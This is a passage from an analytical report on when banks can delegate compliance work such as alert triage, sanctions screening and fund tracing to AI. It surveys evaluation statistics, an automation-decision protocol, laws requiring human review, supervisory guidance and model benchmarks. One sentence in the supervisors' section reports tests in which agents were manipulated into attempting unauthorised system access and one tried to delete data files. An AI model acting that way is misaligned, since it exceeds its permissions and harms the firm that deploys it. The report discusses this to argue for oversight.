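Approving a setting required a lot of checking. In the financial-report experiment, 1,000 evaluations allowed the system to handle an average of only 2.5 per cent of new questions, because no setting passed in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000 evaluations, the share rose to 24.17 per cent, and 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. On the harder questions, the best setting had an error rate of only 1.48 per cent, but 800 evaluations never provided enough evidence for a firm to approve any setting at a 5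 per cent error limit.

The number of evaluations needed grows steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a system with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed 600 evaluations, while one with a rate one point below needed 16,300. They also prove that no procedure can avoid this growth, because running the AI more often shows how many answers pass but not how many are right.

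No practising experts took part. The "expert" labels came from the benchmark's own answers and an automatic grader, which the researchers corrected against the source documents with help from an AI tool. Real analysts would be slower and less consistent. At the earlier rate of 18 cases a day, one analyst would need 278 working days to complete 5,000 evaluations. A large bank might recover that time quickly, but a small lender might not.

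A bank that applied the method carelessly to alerts could also approve useless software. Suppose 3 per cent of a bank's alerts are reportable. Software that closes every alert has an error rate of 3 per cent, so given enough evaluations it would satisfy a 5 per cent limit while missing every reportable alert. If a miss costs $50,000, the cost rule would set the limit at 0.125 per cent. To show with 90 per cent confidence that a single setting meets that limit, experts would have to check about 1,840 closed alerts and find no errors. The guarantee also assumes that the AI system and the mix of tasks stay the same, so the bank would have to start again after a supplier's update or the appearance of a new laundering technique.

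### The Santander protocol

Even thorough checking of answers doesn't measure what a firm loses when people stop doing the work. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, try to include that loss in the decision in *When Not to Automate* (July 2026). The paper sets out a protocol for deciding whether to automate a role before the firm commits to it. They present the protocol as a research proposal, not as the bank's policy.

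An evaluator fills in 40 fields about the role, and fixed formulas turn most of them into scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. Language models may help describe the work but are not used for scoring, so the same inputs always produce the same result. The role then goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails. A role that passes all five gets a final check on its combined score.

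| Gate | Calculation | Condition for passing | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving as a share of current cost | At least 15% | Preserve: people keep the role |
| 2. Tacit knowledge erosion | 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience reduction | 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
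| 4. Regulatory exposure | 0.4 × consequentiality + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal cost | Below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI acts and a person supervises |
| 5. Social capital degradation | 0.35 × relationships + 0.35 × legitimacy + 0.30 × labour | Below 0.70 | Augment: AI assists and a person decides |
| Final check | 0.30 × gate 2 + 0.25 × gate 3 + 0.30 × gate 4 + 0.15 × gate 5 | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

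Tacit knowledge is judgement that people gain through experience and can't fully write down. The score for it rises when documents capture little of the work, when a replacement would need years to learn it and when errors do serious damage. The resilience score covers how well the firm could cope if the automation failed, including whether a manual backup exists and how many other systems depend on the role. Regulatory exposure combines the effect on customers, the country's legal setting and the cost of restoring human oversight. The last score covers whether customers expect to deal with a person, the firm's public image, staff morale and the number of employees involved.

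The final cut-off is lower because moderate risks can add up. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate but fails the final check.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four invented role profiles, each with a net benefit of 50 per cent. Invoice data entry has risk scores between 0 and 0.23 and a combined score of 0.10, so they classify it as a task to automate. Sorting urgent faults in live computer systems stays with people because it scores 0.82 on resilience. The score reflects the lack of a manual backup, the firm's one-hour limit on downtime, and the five other systems that depend on the role. Senior reviews of software architecture also stay with people because they score 0.80 on tacit knowledge. Coaching managers scores 0.83 on social capital, so a person does the coaching and AI may assist.

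A separate measure, automation debt, applies to whole processes, because automating several steps may leave nobody able to do the work even if each step is safe to automate on its own. It is the share of a process's total minutes spent on automated steps. A score of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless the law requires a person at one of the steps that the firm has not fully automated. In the example of a loan application with five steps of equal length, automating all five gives a score of 1.00 and a warning. If a person supervises the underwriting because a regulation requires it, the score is 0.80 and there is no warning.

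Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the protocol. Staff at the lab set the weights and cut-offs by agreement, not from data on past automation. A study comparing the protocol's results with the outcomes of real decisions has begun but has no findings yet. Nobody has measured whether two evaluators would fill in the fields the same way. A firm could also adjust the weights to justify a decision it had already made based on cost.

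None of the examples published with the formulas is a compliance task, but the formulas can be applied to one. This trial uses the job of closing or escalating alerts at a US bank, and assumes that it demands the highest level of expert judgement, that errors are critical and that half of all cases are exceptional. It also assumes partial documentation, five years' experience and a year's training. The tacit-knowledge score is 0.62, which passes. The resilience score is only about 0.13, because the bank has a manual backup and can tolerate two days' delay, and its analysts notice new kinds of crime. Regulatory exposure is 0.44 if no law requires a person, based on three supervisory bodies, past fines and a reversal cost of €200,000. Social capital is about 0.34, since customers rarely deal with an analyst. The combined score is 0.40, which means the job should be automated under the formulas.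 Other evaluators would choose other inputs, but these already favour keeping the analyst.

An odd choice in the resilience formula partly explains this. A role gets a lower risk score, which makes it easier to automate, if its holders detect novel threats. That is hard to reconcile with the gate's stated purpose of protecting people who can cope when software encounters something new. In the published example of a loan-approval role, changing the answer about novel threats from no to yes lowers the resilience score from 0.61 to 0.44. This drop of 0.17 exceeds the 0.12 margin that keeps fault sorting with people.

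A legal requirement can also fail to change the result. If the same alert job were in Spain and the law required a human reviewer, its regulatory exposure would rise to 0.66. It would still pass the gate, mainly because it involves no credit decisions, and the final result would still be to automate it. A firm would need to check for such requirements before calculating any score.

The debt measure has the opposite fault of giving legal requirements too much weight. Having one legally required reviewer prevents a warning, even if that person approves every case in ten seconds, but having a careful reviewer whom the firm chooses to employ does not. The measure also misleads by counting minutes. Suppose gathering Marek's records takes 40 minutes and deciding what they mean takes three. Automating only the gathering scores 0.93 and triggers a warning if no law requires a person, whereas automating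 only the decision scores 0.07 and triggers no warning.

### Criteria for a single step

A bank would learn more by assessing individual steps than whole roles, because an analyst's job includes both work that software does better and work that software should not do alone. The theories above suggest seven questions to ask about each step. The table applies them to two steps in Marek's case.

| Criterion | Adding up Marek's transfers | Deciding whether the $60,000 is explained |
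|---|---|---|
| Codifiability: can someone write down the correct procedure? | Yes, once the dates are set | Only in part, since honest sources of money vary too much |
| Context outside the file: could a missing fact change the answer? | No, if the payment records are complete | Yes, the death and the house sale |
| Reversibility: can the firm undo a mistake? | Yes, by running the sum again | Often not, because the money has moved on |
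| Cost of a miss: who suffers, and how much? | Little harm if a later reader sees the figures | A mule stays active, or an honest customer comes under suspicion |
| Novelty: do the cases change? | No | Yes, criminals invent new explanations |
| Checkability: can someone tell whether the answer was right? | Yes, in minutes | Rarely, because most closed alerts bring no further news |
| Duty to give reasons: must someone explain the result? | The calculation is the explanation | Yes, if the bank files a report |

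Averaging the answers would repeat the fault in the Santander protocol, where low scores on some questions can cancel out a high score on the one that matters. The missing fact is reason enough to keep a person involved in the decision about the $60,000, however well that step does on the other criteria. None of the answers is a reason to keep a person involved in the addition.

Many steps fall between these two, and a firm can often divide them further. Software could search public records for a house sale in the name of Marek's mother and attach what it finds, but a person would still have to ask him about the four recipients. An analyst who learns that there are five siblings will notice that $60,000 makes five shares of $12,000, and that Marek kept one.

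## Decisions that law and supervisors reserve for people

Before a firm applies criteria like these, it has to find out whether the law already reserves the step for a person. Some laws require a person to take part in the decision itself, while others require one only after somebody complains. In the United States, the main duties to report suspicious activity and settle credit disputes require a proper inquiry, but not necessarily one by a person.

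### Taking on and dropping customers

The most direct rule for banks comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which sets common anti-money-laundering duties for banks and other covered firms. Most of these duties start to apply in July 2027. Its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows firms to make decisions using automated processes and AI, but paragraph 5 sets three conditions. The systems may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer due diligence. Customers may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report. Some decisions also need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".

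Those decisions are whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer, whether to carry out a one-off transaction for someone without an account, and whether to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

Suppose software at the Polish bank of Marek's sister responds to her $12,000 payment by proposing to close her account or put her under closer checks. Once the regulation applies, a person will have to consider whether that proposal is right. But if the software finds the payment harmless and closes the alert, the bank has made none of the listed decisions, so this paragraph of the regulation does not require a reviewer. The rule therefore protects an honest customer from a mistaken closure but does much less to catch a money mule who already has an account.

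The wording covers approvals as well as refusals, which could be awkward for online banks that open accounts within minutes. A bank that receives 10,000 applications a month would need about seven people to review them at five minutes each. It might argue that a decision is "subject to" human intervention as long as somebody can step in, which would let staff monitor approvals in bulk. The stated purpose counts against that reading, because a person who never looks at an application can hardly ensure that the decision on it is accurate. Article 76 doesn't define meaningful human intervention, so supervisors or courts will have to decide whether bulk monitoring is enough.

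### Decisions made solely by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a broader rule that already applies to firms of every kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by other laws, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

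The EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) made it much harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a lender with a score for a woman whose loan application the lender then refused. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to the woman, and the lender couldn't explain it.

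That ruling complicates some common advice. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a vendor article, tells compliance teams to distinguish automating the risk assessment from automating the decision about a person. The distinction helps in mapping the workflow, but it offers little legal protection if staff refuse everyone who scores above 0.80, because the score then decides the outcome and staff only record it.

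In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in 2025, the Court considered what a firm must tell people about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her a poor risk. The Court said she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the agency had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed this would expose trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to the information against the agency's interest in secrecy.

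The SCHUFA ruling concerns when a firm needs a person involved in a decision, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles the customer to the information she needs to argue her case to that person. Marek's sister can't usefully contest the closure of her account if she doesn't know that a large payment from a new foreign sender caused it. In money-laundering cases the bank may be unable to tell her everything, because it must keep any suspicion report secret. She then won't know what to correct, so the reviewer is her main protection.

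The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 by replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow firms to make significant decisions by software alone. Firms must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British bank can therefore often let software refuse a customer and provide human review afterwards. This costs less than reviewing every case, but only customers who object get a review.

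### Complaints and refusals

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to online platforms. A platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small platforms are generally exempt.

Reviewing decisions only when someone complains works reasonably well if the person harmed knows what happened and cares enough to object. A shopkeeper who loses the account she sells through will probably complain. But this approach would be useless for catching wrongly closed alerts, because the only person who could object benefits from the mistake.

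California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, prohibits health insurers from using AI or other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the recommendation of the patient's own provider and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still let software approve care, such as a routine scan.

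Requiring a person for refusals suits health insurance, since wrongly refusing treatment usually does more harm than wrongly paying for a scan. By contrast, the structuring plan that the OCC accepted in 2019 let software file reports but not dismiss alerts, because missing a crime was the more harmful error. Where no law applies, a firm can use the same reasoning to identify which outcome would do the most damage if it were wrong, and require a person to approve it.

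### American duties to investigate

The US rule on suspicious activity reports doesn't mention human review. It requires a bank to file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the customer arranged the transaction to evade reporting rules. The same standard applies to a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts", including the transaction's background.

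The third test fits Marek's case almost exactly. His transfers are unusual for him, so the outcome depends on whether they have a reasonable explanation. Software could in principle examine the available facts, but only if it has them. The test for evasion is easier to automate, as the OCC accepted for structuring.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives credit bureaus a comparable duty. A bureau that receives a dispute about an entry in someone's file must conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation", normally within 30 days, and consider the relevant information that the consumer sends. The lender that supplied the entry must investigate too. The statute doesn't require a person to carry out either investigation.

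*Johnson v. MBNA*, a 2004 federal appeals case, shows that having a person review a dispute isn't enough either. The bank MBNA claimed that Linda Johnson was jointly liable for a credit card debt, while she said she had only been an authorised user. When she disputed the entry on her credit report, MBNA's staff checked her details against the bank's own computer record and confirmed the debt without consulting underlying documents, such as the original application. The court upheld a jury's verdict against the bank, reasoning that an investigation requires some careful inquiry.

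MBNA's employees had compared one record with another, which software could do in a fraction of a second. If the computer record was wrong, the comparison would confirm the error every time. The staff needed to check evidence outside that record, and a bank that automates the comparison today must still arrange for a person or a system to do so.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. Businesses that use it must give notice beforehand and, subject to exceptions, let people opt out. These duties do not apply when a business involves a person to the required standard, so businesses have an incentive to use human review but are not required to. The rules will affect banks less than employers, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal data covered by the federal financial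 privacy law.

| Law | Decision covered | Must a person take part? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) | Taking on, refusing or keeping a customer, or changing the checks | Yes | From 10 July 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, unless an exception applies | Since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same kinds of decision | Usually only on request | Since February 2026 |
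| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | A platform's response to a user's complaint | Yes, in supervising the response | Since February 2024 |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | Yes, a qualified clinician | Since January 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions, such as those on jobs and housing | No, but it removes other duties | From January 2027 |
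| US suspicious activity rule | Whether to report a transaction | No, but some cases require an examination of the facts | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Whether a disputed entry is accurate | No, but the investigation must be reasonable | In force |

### When human intervention counts

A law that requires human involvement achieves little if the person involved can approve everything without reading it. Legislators and regulators have therefore tried to describe what kind of involvement is sufficient, and their descriptions overlap considerably.

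In guidelines on Article 22 revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A firm is still subject to Article 22 if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result.

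California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than the British statute does. Under California's rules, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the result. The British test is whether there is "meaningful human involvement", and firms must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. Ministers may add detail through regulations.

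The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. For high-risk systems, it requires the people responsible for oversight to have competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must let them understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Competence and authority recur throughout these tests, and most also require the reviewer to look at information beyond the software's recommendation. Time appears less often in the legal texts, although nobody can consider all the relevant data without it. A reviewer who handles 300 cases in six working hours has 72 seconds for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, the bank can't honestly claim that its reviewer has considered it, however senior the reviewer is.

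In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published draft practices on AI. The draft describes meaningful oversight as people having "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Adding incentive improves on the usual legal tests. An analyst may have full formal power to reject a recommendation but know that each rejection takes half an hour to justify, while an approval takes one click and counts towards a daily target. The draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

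The FSB also called it a common misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It advised firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. This pattern doesn't prove that oversight is failing, since an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if the software were nearly always right. Determining whether oversight works requires evidence about whether reviewers notice errors, which legal texts can't provide.

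A reviewer could meet most of these tests and still lack a decisive fact that isn't in the file, such as Marek's house sale. The legal tests refer to "relevant" data or "available" facts, and a bank might interpret both terms to mean whatever its systems already hold. For decisions that depend on outside context, a firm should let its reviewers ask the customer, even though the law doesn't clearly require it.

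### What financial supervisors expect

The FSB published its 12 final practices on 15 October 2026. They cover matters from board responsibility to outside suppliers, and one concerns human oversight. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that they are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks. They don't bind banks as Article 22 does, but national supervisors may well draw on them when writing their own guidance.

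The final version is stricter about AI agents than the draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. In the draft, the FSB had already suggested approval for transactions above a certain value and for steps outside the agent's original scope.

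The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms, as they use more agents, should adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites another reason from the report: an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

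The change is sensible. A manager who has watched a new analyst handle 50 ordinary cases well can fairly expect the analyst to handle a slightly odd 51st case reasonably and to ask when unsure. Good results on ordinary cases are weaker evidence of how an AI agent will handle an odd one. The final report describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. Employees do such things too, but the controls that deter them, such as the threat of dismissal, have no obvious equivalent for software.

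In its draft, the FSB reserves human approval of every decision for situations where accuracy matters more than speed, and accepts that software may have to do some of the monitoring. It also accepts that a bank may prefer a less explainable model for fraud detection if the model predicts better, but advises more caution for lending and insurance decisions that could greatly affect customers.

In one of the draft's case studies, people at a large international bank approve fraud detection rules rather than individual cases. An agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules, and the bank's fraud analysts review and approve each one before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The bank attributes part of the fall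 to the agent, but the case study includes no comparison that would show how much. The design gives people control over a judgement that affects thousands of payments, which may be a better use of their time than approving the payments one by one.

Industry bodies wanted to keep this flexibility. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) said the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the point that failing to adopt AI carries risks. GFMA represents financial firms that would have to comply, but its concern about case studies is fair. An approval step that suits a card fraud team could be pointless in a small insurer, and examiners may still look for it.

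Regional supervisors have also generally asked for oversight in proportion to the risk. Under the European Banking Authority's 2022 guidelines on remote onboarding, firms should set out which steps are fully automated and which require human intervention. To do this honestly, a firm has to identify where software alone decides. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles in 2018 that hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones and give customers a way to request a review. In November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk, which include human oversight among the controls firms should apply in proportion to the risk.

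The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged automation for some tasks and restrained it for others. In August 2024 it told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. The following month it asked banks to study the feasibility of using AI to monitor transactions for suspicious activity, and to submit plans for doing so. These positions are consistent because monitoring software looks for cases that deserve attention, whereas a chatbot that gives a customer false information does harm before anyone checks.

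### Proposals to lighten the rules

The strongest pressure in the other direction comes from the US Treasury. A rule that its bureau FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would require financial institutions to give more attention to higher-risk customers and activities and less to lower-risk ones. BDO (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, explains that the rule would expressly require a documented risk assessment and a compliance officer based in the United States. The officer would be responsible for the whole programme, so this requirement would not reserve any particular decision for a person.

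FinCEN (2026) listed reducing the compliance burden among its aims. The Treasury Secretary described the change as a move away from "the volume of paperwork" and towards stopping actual threats. The number of false positives is a good reason for that move.

Supervisors would also reserve enforcement and other serious action for "significant or systemic" failures. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reports that the proposal supports the use of AI in anti-money-laundering programmes and tries to remove disincentives to adopting it. One such disincentive would be punishment for every missed case. A bank that samples cases below its threshold may discover that it failed to report some of them, so it would be safer not looking. Tolerance for isolated errors could therefore encourage banks to sample for cases their software overlooks.

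The same tolerance could also weaken the financial case for human review. In the earlier cost example, a $50,000 miss put the cut-off for human review at a 0.125 per cent chance that an alert is reportable. If most of that $50,000 is possible fines and the bank comes to expect a cost of only $5,000, the cut-off rises to 1.25 per cent. The harm to victims would be the same, but the bank would have a reason to leave alerts unread at up to ten times the previous cut-off. The size of this effect depends largely on whether examiners would treat a badly set threshold as one technical defect or as a systemic failure. A threshold that affects every customer should surely count as a systemic failure.

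The rule was still a proposal in August 2026, when BDO reported that FinCEN had announced no date for completing it. The comment period had closed on 9 June, and firms would have about 12 months to comply after a final rule. The Federal Reserve issued its own version in July, without the other banking agencies' proposed requirement to notify and consult FinCEN 30 days before significant supervisory action.

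A further proposal, dated 17 November 2026, would ease the checks on companies that open accounts. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that banks could obtain ownership information from third parties instead of the company, provided the company certifies that the information is accurate. This would make collection easier to automate, but it would also make it easier for a false certificate to pass through several systems without reaching anyone who might question it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

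The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, including human oversight, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission mainly argued that the technical standards firms would use to show compliance weren't ready. That is a reasonable ground for delaying penalties and certification, but a firm doesn't need a technical standard to give its reviewers the authority to overrule software.

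The delay affects credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, both of which the AI Act classes as high-risk. It matters much less for transaction monitoring, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and no other category clearly covers a bank's checks for money laundering. Article 76(5) is in a separate law, so the delay doesn't change when it applies. A European bank will need meaningful human intervention in decisions to accept or drop customers nearly five months before the AI Act requires human oversight of the software that scores their loan applications.

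## Tests of AI systems on compliance tasks

Where the law doesn't settle whether a step can be automated, a firm can look at how well AI systems perform it. Researchers and software vendors have tested models on compliance tasks by comparing their answers with accepted ones. The models do best when the answer follows from a rule or a comparison. But most of these tests provide a complete file, whereas an analyst reviewing Marek's account has to work out that something is missing.

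### A vendor's test of 120 tasks

EQS Group ran the broadest test with BCM, a German association of compliance managers. EQS Group is a German company that sells compliance software, so it benefits if compliance teams trust AI. Its *AI in Compliance moves from hype to results* (2025) reports scores for six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Mistral Large 2. The 120 tasks covered ten areas, including assessing risks and reviewing whistleblowers' reports, and used both real and synthetic documents. Some tasks had one correct answer, and BCM members helped judge the open-ended ones.

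Gemini scored 86.7 per cent overall, GPT-5 scored 86.5 and Mistral Large 2 came last with 70.1. The models averaged 91.8 per cent at matching sets of data and 90.8 per cent at applying a set of rules to a described situation to make a decision. Gemini and GPT-5 were almost level overall, but on data analysis Gemini scored 88 per cent and GPT-5 scored 62. GPT-4o scored 28. GPT-5 had the best score for open-ended writing, such as a report on an internal investigation, with 67.4 per cent.

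In *Where in the Loop?*, Holmes (2025), EQS's director of compliance and ethics strategy, concludes that the models are strong on rule-driven work but struggle in the "messy middle", where someone has to weigh intent and culture. Her example is telling a mistake in an expense report from a deliberate scheme. Her conclusion is plausible, but the announced scores group tasks by type of work and do not isolate intent or culture. A model could do badly at data analysis, for example, because it handles figures poorly rather than because it misjudges people.

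EQS also reported only three clear hallucinations (invented facts), a rate of 0.71 per cent. That rate is apparently based on about 420 answers, although six models doing 120 tasks each would produce 720. When EQS repeated multiple-choice tasks three times, most models gave the same answer in over 95 per cent of cases. Consistency is useful to an auditor, but a model can consistently misread a policy.

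One part of the test followed a disclosed conflict of interest, such as an employee's brother working for a supplier, through five steps. Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks* reports that the models were perfect at choosing a category for the disclosure but much worse at identifying what else the firm should find out before judging the corruption risk. In Marek's case, that second step would lead an analyst to ask about the house.

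This finding may no longer hold for newer models. EQS Group's *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* (May 2026) tested four later models on the same 120 tasks. GPT-5.4 came first with 87.6 per cent, less than a point above Gemini's earlier score, but scores for open-ended work rose by as much as 17 to 18 points. GPT-5.4 also scored above 90 per cent on every step of the conflict-of-interest process.

EQS scored the steps separately and never ran a connected workflow, but it announced that these results make automated multi-step workflows "a practical reality". If each of five steps went right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all five would go right only 59 per cent of the time. The true figure could be higher, since a later step might catch an earlier mistake, or lower, since a disclosure put in the wrong category may go to a reviewer who never sees the relevant policy.

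Holmes would have people make a few kinds of decisions, including final case closures, exceptions in sanctions screening and approvals of high-value business partners. At a bank, people would then have to read most of the alerts, because most end in closure.

### Comparing names and addresses

Sanctions screening has been tested more carefully. Banks usually screen with fuzzy matching, which calculates how similar two pieces of text are, for example by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into the other. "Havin Bank Ltd" and "Haven Banking Co." both look much like "Havin Bank Limited", but only the first is an abbreviation of it. A language model can make this distinction because its training data contains enough company names.

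In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured how much language models help with this screening. They work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own. They took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with four others: an identical one, a plausible variant, a similar but different one, and an unrelated one. They used GPT-4o to help write the close variants, which they then reviewed. Four large models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro) and four smaller ones from the same families scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

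Compared with the best fuzzy method, the large models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives and found 11 per cent more of the true matches. The smaller models found just as many and cut false positives by 80 per cent. But the large models took about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took 0.007 seconds.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade. The software accepts exact matches and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, dismisses pairs scoring below 45, and sends the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 per cent without reducing accuracy. They based the cut-offs on how fuzzy scores related to screening outcomes in their own study, so a bank would need to test them on its own names.

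The test was easier than a bank's work in several ways. Half the pairs were true matches, whereas hardly any bank customers are on a sanctions list. The names came from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, although the lists draw most heavily on languages such as Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Allen and Hatfield also left out individuals, whose names often have several transliterations, so the results don't show how a model would handle a person such as Marek's sister.

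The answer key marks "Haven Banking Co." as a different organisation, which is fair when the name is the only evidence. But a sanctioned bank might choose such a name to get past the filter, and detecting this would require ownership records or other evidence beyond the names.

The language models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference to the results. This makes the threshold easier to set, but it leaves few cases with intermediate scores that could be used to flag them for human review. Even when such a model is wrong, its score will usually be near 0 or 100.

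OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift towards "narrative matching", which compares what is known about people as well as their names. Friends do something similar when they identify a Stephen by his old school or a former girlfriend rather than his tax number. OpenSanctions, which compiles data on sanctioned people, says its experiments with language models are already changing what it collects. Software could use biographical details to rule out Marek's sister, but only if her bank knows more about her than a surname and an initial.

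Clearing near misses between company names is the task in this section with the best case for delegation. A bank would still have to check a sample of the names the software cleared, because a study that used mostly invented variants can't show how many real variants the software would miss.

### Sorting alerts when true cases are rare

Scores are lower for alerts, which require a decision about behaviour. Torres and colleagues tested their triage system on synthetic data because banks keep real transactions confidential. It performed better overall than fixed rules, other machine-learning methods and language models without its checks. Its F1 score for the decision to escalate was 0.62. F1 combines precision, the share of escalated alerts that deserved it, with recall, the share of deserving alerts that the system escalated. If both were 0.62, the system would miss 38 of every 100 alerts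 it should have escalated, and 38 of every 100 escalations would be mistakes.

That may be good enough for ordering an analyst's queue, but far too weak for closing alerts without human review. The same system scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported its reasoning. The citations make its recommendations easier to check, but an analyst who follows one will nearly always find a real document even when the recommendation is wrong.

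Test scores can also overstate how well a model will perform in a real queue, where reportable alerts are rare. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of reportable alerts and wrongly escalates 10 per cent of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, 90 per cent of its escalations would be correct. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with only 50 reportable ones, it would escalate 45 of those along with 95 harmless ones, so only 32 per cent would be correct. It would also close the other five reportable alerts. A bank should therefore ask for precision and recall at its own share of reportable alerts before relying on any accuracy figure.

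### Agents that trace stolen money

*AMLBench* uses a newer model and a longer task than any in the EQS tests. Its agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, started from a few known transfers in each of 24 cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025 and had up to 50 rounds of queries to find the rest. The answer key came from two earlier academic studies that traced the funds using public reports and addresses already linked to the incidents.

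The median precision was 95 per cent and the median recall 66 per cent, but results differed enormously between cases, as these five show.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers the agent submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.3% |
| ATO | 51 | 333 | 15.3% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
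| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |

The Bybit case is the most worrying result for delegation. A supervisor who checked every entry on the agent's list would find that 94 per cent were right, but could not tell from the list that 99 per cent of the relevant transfers were missing. The other two very large cases had the same problem, with precision above 85 per cent and recall below 2 per cent. OCBC's success rate of 89 per cent also doesn't show how much was missed.

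In BadgerDAO the agent's queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only six transfers. Only one of those was relevant, and the agent had been given it as its starting clue. In ATO the agent submitted the 51 relevant transfers along with 282 irrelevant ones. An investigator could work through that list in a day or two, so the second mistake is much easier to tolerate.

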